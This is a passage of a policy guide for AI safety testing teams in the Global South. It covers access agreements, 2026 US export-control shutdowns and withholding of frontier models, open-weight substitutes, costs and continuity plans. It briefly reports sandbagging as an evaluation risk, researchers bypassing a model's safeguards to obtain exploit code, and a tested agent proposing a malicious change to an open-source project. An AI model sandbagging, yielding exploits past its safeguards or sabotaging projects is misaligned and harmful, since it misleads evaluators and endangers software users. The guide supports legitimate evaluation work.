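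The 90 days in Clause 2 leave less time for testing than they appear to. If staff checks take six weeks and account setup takes one more, 49 days are gone. If scoring takes another five weeks, the team has six days to run the prompts, fix mistakes and run them again. The developer could also update the model during this period, and nobody would know which version gave the bad advice.

Clause 6 is easy to miss. If the usage policy forbids harmful prompts, the team breaks the agreement by doing the work it agreed to do. The developer can then end the test under clause 7, and the team must destroy the evidence under clause 4.

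Under the rewritten terms, the developer gives up its veto, its unrestricted access to the prompts and its right to end the agreement without giving a reason. It still gets 30 days' notice of unfavourable results, a chance to correct mistakes and a guarantee that attack prompts stay private. Favourable results are also more valuable to it, because readers know that it couldn't have blocked unfavourable ones. The team accepts a month's delay and can never publish some details. In return, it gets a stable model, enough time to test it and evidence it can keep, and the minister hears the results immediately.

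If the developer accepts everything except clause 5, the team could keep its tests of the public chatbot outside the agreement and publish those, as long as the confidentiality clause doesn't cover them. It could also insist on the right to say that it tested the unfiltered version and that the developer blocked publication of the results. If the developer refuses that too, the team should probably turn down access to the unfiltered version, unless a confidential briefing would be enough for the ministry's decision.

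### Signs that a signed agreement is hollow

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Some signs of this are visible in the agreement itself, while others appear only after the work was due to start.

- The press release promises testing, but the signed text mentions only "collaboration" or "dialogue".
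- The text doesn't name a model version, a start date or a person who has to provide the login.
- The veto is in another document. A usage policy or confidentiality deed can take away a right to publish that the main agreement grants.
- The team may not reveal how much access it had, or that the developer asked for changes.
- The developer provides the model without the information needed to understand the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes the testing organisation METR, which reported this problem after its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and added that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging".
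- The developer decides on renewal after reading the report, and doesn't have to give reasons.
- Two months after the signing ceremony, nobody on the team has logged in.

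## When access is refused or withdrawn

An access agreement binds the developer, but the developer's government can still block access. In June 2026 the United States cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models without notice. In September it asked developers to keep new models from Britain's institute until American agencies had tested them. A team in the Global South therefore needs a plan for losing access even when the developer is willing to provide it. The same plan will help if the developer refuses.

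### The June order

Anthropic's own restrictions came first. By June, the roughly 50 organisations that had received Claude Mythos Preview in April had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wanted organisations whose software many others rely on, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small country's payment system could struggle to qualify on that basis.

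Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of those countries, which the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. India is on it, but no African or Latin American country is. (With 14 names for more than 15 countries, the list is probably incomplete.)

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government those models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence.

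Even a voluntary American review affects foreign testers. A 20-business-day test takes about four weeks, so if a developer allows only a month between finishing a model and launching it, the review could leave foreign testers no time before the launch.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and received an export control directive three days later. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

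The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit-writing task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. This is the restricted company's account, but if it is right, the order removed a model over something attackers could already do with other tools.

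Testing before launch hadn't prevented any of this. Britain's institute, the US government and private organisations had all helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, so foreign partners still lacked access after the legal restriction ended, while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" over foreign organisations.

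A team that started a 20-day test of Fable 5 on launch day would have lost 12 of its working days. A foreign team testing Mythos 5 would have lost the rest of its test, with no date for resuming.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic's quarrels with the administration don't fully explain the episode. When the controls ended, the government still hadn't decided what role it wanted in reviewing models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

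Another such order could be worse for foreign users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. It would then have fewer angry customers and perhaps less reason to restore access quickly.

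### Britain goes to the back of the queue

Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that it was the first major model a developer had withheld from Britain's institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get it. Around the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so withholding Mythos at first looked like one company's decision.

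By late September, withholding new models from the British looked more like American policy. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5.

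On paper, the British only had to wait their turn. In practice, a tester whose turn comes after the launch has lost pre-release access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which had received no immediate comment from either company or the president's representatives. In December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, so the institute seems to have regained access to Anthropic's models.

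People drew different conclusions from the September dispute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought a British AI strategy that relied on the British institute for more than two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, giving the American institute access first means the stronger team gets the model later.

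The reversal is only slight evidence against McBride's forecast, since an administration that changed its mind in under three weeks could do so again. The dispute also weakens the case for a team in Nairobi or Dhaka to rely on a partner institute. If the British team had agreed to run someone else's Kiswahili prompts on a new model in September, those tests would have been delayed too.

### What India and the EU's agency got

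India asked for access throughout this period. In early June, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a few unnamed Indian organisations had received Mythos Preview. The order of 12 June named only the two newer models, so these organisations could presumably keep using it. The government itself was still negotiating.

Indian officials raised the shutdown at a summit in Washington later that month. On 25 June, the IT ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the Americans had assured India that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). His statement is one side's account of the conversation, and he himself described the assurance as "an understanding". It also didn't help the government get Mythos, because it covered only access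 that India already had.

In July, talks with the American authorities and Anthropic were still going on. Meanwhile, the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, set up what Krishnan called a "dry run". Its staff used other models to search code for flaws, fix them and work out procedures they could reuse when Mythos arrived.

Two news reports give different versions of Krishnan's estimate of how good these substitutes were. On 3 July he said that existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing exercise, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) gave the same range for the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offered. The difference matters because a weaker model might complete 70 per cent of a checklist and still miss all the hardest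 flaws. Neither article explains where the figure came from.

CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes ministry sources who said that the agency would experiment slowly, since "the cure should not be worse than the problem". They expected the model to help CERT-In find vulnerabilities and respond to threats.

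This access lets CERT-In use Mythos to test software, but nothing in the published accounts gives the agency the right to attack the model's safeguards, run a version without them or publish findings about the model. CERT-In does plan to study the model's capabilities and risks before using it more widely, as any careful customer would. Anthropic hasn't published the terms, so they could include a right to evaluate Mythos, but the public record doesn't show one. A safety team in Delhi that wants to evaluate the model could ask CERT-In what terms it signed.

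ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access about two months before CERT-In, and it already had OpenAI's latest models when it got Mythos 5, The New Indian Express reported. Its testing sounds closer to evaluation than anything reported from India, but the EU's spokesman didn't give the terms of access either. When he confirmed the access, ENISA still didn't have Mythos 5.1, which had been released nine days earlier.

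| | Britain's institute | ENISA | CERT-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos, version not reported |
| Access reported | April 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Reported purpose | Measuring the model's hacking ability | Testing the model | Finding flaws in software |
| Right to evaluate | Yes | Apparently, but terms unpublished | Not shown |
| Published findings on the model | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

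Applying has since become easier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply for access through a verification programme, and it names no eligible or excluded countries. A central bank could apply as a defender without waiting for its foreign ministry. It should read the data terms first, because Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, and the bank's prompts might describe weaknesses in a national payment system. Approval would cover only use of the model, so a team that wants to publish an evaluation needs separate permission.

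### Security reasons, and the pull of Chinese models

There are good reasons to restrict a model like Mythos. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release of such a model. Defenders also need time, because checking and repairing thousands of flaws takes longer than finding them.

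Evaluators add some risk of their own. On 28 July the AI Security Institute discovered that an agent it was testing had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Staff at the institute, a trusted tester that can switch off a model's filters, began investigating within minutes of an alert. A new team might not have noticed the proposal until someone complained.

But a delay protects only those who can use it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A bank in Dhaka benefits when an American partner fixes a flaw in software they both run, but this doesn't protect the bank's payment software, which a local firm wrote. After those 6 to 12 months, attackers may have an equally good model.

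RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that restrictions also have a political downside, because they will encourage countries in the Global South to rely on open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Singapore has built its national programme on it. Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

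These examples show that Chinese models are popular, but not that American restrictions are the reason. Qwen is free to download and anyone can adapt it, which would attract a ministry with a small budget even without the restrictions. Singapore chose Qwen even though it has better access to frontier testing than almost anyone else in Asia. The June shutdown probably added a reason to choose Qwen, since no government can remotely switch off a model that someone has already downloaded.

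RUSI objects that nobody has published the criteria for tiered access, in which only vetted people get the most capable or least protected versions, or a way to appeal. It does not oppose the tiers themselves. This criticism seems right. A ban based on nationality is a particularly crude tier because it treats CERT-In the same as a criminal gang. Supervised evaluation also carries much less risk than a general release, so security concerns are a better reason to vet a team from Accra carefully than to turn it away.

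### How far behind are open-weight models?

By the usual measures, open-weight models are not very far behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the best closed models on public sale, and put the gap at about three months on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

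Neither figure shows how far behind a model is in Hausa or how well its safeguards work. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that developers keep from the public, which are the ones a central bank is most likely to worry about.

If the same cybersecurity gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared in roughly October or November, about when CERT-In got Mythos. After a government has negotiated for six months, attackers may be able to download something close to the model it first asked for, although Anthropic has released three newer versions since then.

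Downloaded models have limits as a long-term plan, because a team can keep the ones it has but can't make a company publish the next one. In a 2025 essay on open models and African safety research, Brookings points out that developers alone decide what to share, and that OpenAI and Mistral had both become less open.

### What carries over to closed models

| Finding on an open-weight model | Does it hold for a closed model? |
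|---|---|
| A translated prompt doesn't mean what the English one meant | Yes, because the fault is in the test |
| An automated judge misses harmful answers in Kiswahili | Probably, but check a sample of the closed model's answers |
| The model can carry out a particular attack | Attackers have this ability now, and a stronger closed model probably has it too, though its filters may block it |
| The model can't carry out the attack | No |
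| The model gives dangerous health advice in Amharic | No, but it suggests prompts to try |
| A jailbreak gets past the safeguards | Sometimes, so test it with permission |
| Fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability | The method may work elsewhere, but the result applies only to this model |

Results about safeguards are the least likely to carry over from open-weight models to closed ones, because each developer trains and filters its models differently. Even the two open-weight models in the Network's multilingual exercise got very different results on the same Kiswahili prompts. A closed product may also have separate filters or send some questions to another model, as Fable 5 did, and no test of an open-weight model can reproduce that.

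Testing an open-weight model's abilities is informative mainly when the model succeeds. Suppose the central bank's team rents a server and finds that an open-weight model can break into the copy of the payment system. The bank should shorten the deadline for repairs even without access to Mythos, because any competent criminal could already run the same attack. If the open-weight model fails, the bank has learned very little about Mythos.

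Open-weight models can also help outsiders check a claim about a closed one. Anthropic ran this kind of check in June by giving the disputed task to weaker models to see whether Fable 5 had provided anything new. If the prompts were public, a team without access to Fable 5 could repeat most of that comparison.

### The cost of running a model locally

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the main constraint is memory. A model compressed to four bits per parameter needs about half a gigabyte for every billion parameters. Gemma 2 (27B), from the multilingual exercise, would need about 14 gigabytes and fit on one good gaming GPU. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes, or a server with eight large GPUs. Compression can change a model's answers, especially in languages it handles poorly, so the team should record which version it ran.

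Few African researchers have a server like that. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform. Only 1 per cent had a GPU on the premises and 4 per cent paid for one in the cloud, while the rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Most of those who paid could afford about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100.

That is nearly $17 an hour, several times the usual rent for a single A100, so the figure may be for a server with several of them. The essay also puts the cost of an A100 at 75 per cent of Kenya's GDP per person, or about $1,500. A100s sold for many times that, so this figure is probably for a cheaper card. A team should get its own quotes before writing a budget.

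The survey's price of $17 an hour is still good enough for an example. This example assumes that it rents an eight-GPU server, which generates 1,000 tokens a second by processing many prompts at once. At 1,000 tokens an answer, the 22,500-answer language test costed earlier would take a little over six hours and cost about $104. The same test on Fable 5.2 would cost about $954. If the models reasoned at length and generated 10,000 tokens per answer, the server would need about 63 hours and cost roughly $1,040, just over one month's budget for those data scientists.

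The scorers would still cost $7,500, so using a local model for a language test saves some money but doesn't reduce the largest expense. Computing costs matter more for agent tests, fine-tuning, and teams that want a server available all year.

A six-hour evaluation run will usually finish without a power cut, since sub-Saharan African countries have an average of 87 blackouts a year, about one every four days. If the power does fail, a program that saves each answer as it arrives will lose only a few minutes' work.

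Renting servers from an American cloud company carries the same risk as using a developer's API, because an export order could cut off access there too. A university's own server is slower and harder to maintain, but nobody abroad can cut off access to it.

Most of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied did not control their own resources, but two did. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Uganda, builds translation and speech tools for Ugandan languages. SAfriSenti is a collection of South African social media posts labelled as positive, negative or neutral in tone. Both did specialised language work, for which a fairly small model is often enough, and neither needed a frontier developer's permission to repeat its tests.

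Groups such as Sunbird are good examples for a language team, but less so for a central bank worried about Mythos. Owning a server lets a team choose which published models to run, but it doesn't give the team access to a restricted model. Even Sunbird depends on Alibaba's decision to publish weights, since it built its 2025 Sunflower models on Alibaba's Qwen 3. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, Sunbird could keep using Qwen 3, but it would eventually need a new base model.

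### A continuity plan

A team should make its plan before it gets access. It can do most of the work in a few weeks. CERT-In's dry run is a reasonable example.

The team should first store its test set so that it can be run on any model, keeping the prompts, translations, scoring rules and software settings on its own disks, with a second copy in another building. The agreement also has to let the team keep the models' answers. During a test, someone should download the complete answers every day, because the June order arrived late on a Friday and took effect at once.

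Teams should also run the prompts in random order. Suppose access ends after a model has answered 310 of 500 prompts and failed 10 per cent of those. With a random order, the team can still report a failure rate of 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points instead of the 2.6 it would have had with all 500. If it ran all the health questions first and the fraud questions last, it may have no results on fraud.

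The team should then arrange access to models from more than one developer, at least one of them outside the United States. Access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models protects against a decision by either company, and it helped Britain in early September. It protects much less against a decision by the US government, which approached both companies in June and again in September. A French or Chinese model would give the team an alternative under a different government, though that government could also impose restrictions. Keeping access to each developer's previous model is also worthwhile, since the June order didn't affect Anthropic's older models.

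Next, the team needs a local baseline, one open-weight model that it downloads, stores and never updates. It runs the full test set on this model whenever it tests a closed one. The baseline can't stand in for the closed model, but it shows whether the test has changed. If the stored model fails on 18 per cent of prompts in March and 25 per cent in September, the scorers have probably become stricter or somebody has altered the prompts. Rescoring 50 of the old answers should show which. Without a baseline, the team might blame the closed model's developer for the whole change in that model's scores.

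The official who will use the results should agree in advance what to do if they never arrive. The central bank could commit to shortening its repair deadline if an open-weight model breaks into the test system, or if it has no results for the restricted model by a fixed date. A ministry buying a chatbot could refuse to sign the contract until someone has finished the test.

Finally, the team should publish a record of each test, even an unfinished one. The record should include the model version, the dates, the kind of access, the number of prompts completed and any reason the developer gave for ending access. An institute that still has the model could then run the remaining 190 prompts. The team should publish refusals too, with the date of each request and reply. The White House reportedly dropped its request about Britain 17 days after Politico revealed it. The timing may be a coincidence,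 but the article gave officials in London something published to cite, and a public record of refusals would do the same for the team.
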